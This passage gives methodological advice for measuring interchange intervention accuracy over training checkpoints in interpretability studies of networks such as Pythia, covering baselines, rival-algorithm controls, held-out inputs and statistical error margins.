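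A study of IIA over training has to separate changes in the network from what the alignment map contributes. Before they see the results, researchers should fix the type of map, which is the most important choice, as well as the layer, the number of swapped coordinates and the amount of training for the map. If they instead choose the most successful layer at each checkpoint, they need to make the final measurement on inputs they didn't use to choose it. Using several types of map at every checkpoint would show how far the conclusion depends on the type, as it did for the 410-million-weight Pythia model.

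Running the same search on several untrained networks gives a baseline. One network is not enough, because both the initial weights and the search for a map involve chance. The baseline is still an incomplete control, because a trained network is easier to steer towards sensible answers and may have parasites that an untrained one lacks.

Testing rival algorithms on the same checkpoint helps with this problem. The rivals should include plausible alternatives and rules that wouldn't help the network do the task, such as a carry that changes the sum by 3. Each algorithm needs the same kind of map and the same number of training examples. If IIA rises equally for the proposed algorithm and a nonsensical one, the rise comes from the network becoming easier to steer. If it rises more for the proposed algorithm, that is better evidence that the variable is forming.

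The final test inputs should contain names, numbers or sentence patterns that the map was not trained on. They should also include some pairs in which base and source are identical, or the report should give ordinary task accuracy next to IIA. These checks would show when the map makes a network appear to do a task that it cannot do by itself.

Finally, the results need suitable error estimates. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats IIA as an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. The population matters because some swaps are easier than others. Suppose 98% of swaps succeed when the answer should stay the same, but only 60% when it should change. IIA is 79% if the two kinds are equally common, but about 90% if four-fifths are of the first kind. If the mixture differed between checkpoints, IIA could therefore rise or fall even though the network had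 not changed.

For $n$ independent swaps, the true IIA lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured value with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is about 4.3 percentage points. To reduce the margin to one point, an experimenter needs about 18,400 swaps. These margins are only valid if the experimenter chooses the number of swaps in advance. Someone who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin. With the simplest method that Asiaee describes, it is about 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps. A more efficient method, which adapts to how much the results vary, reduced the cost of reaching a conclusion by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments.

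Comparing many checkpoints also increases the chance of a false finding. A simple correction to give 95% confidence that all 154 Pythia checkpoints fall within their margins at once widens the margin for 1,000 swaps from 4.3 to 6.6 points. Using the same input pairs at each checkpoint makes differences between checkpoints easier to detect.

All these margins describe one network with one fixed map, so they do not cover the variation between training runs or between searches that start from different random maps. If researchers report only the best of five searches, as in some of the results for untrained networks, IIA will tend to be higher than in a typical search, however many swaps they test. A study across checkpoints therefore needs to repeat both the training and the search for the map, and report the spread of all the results.
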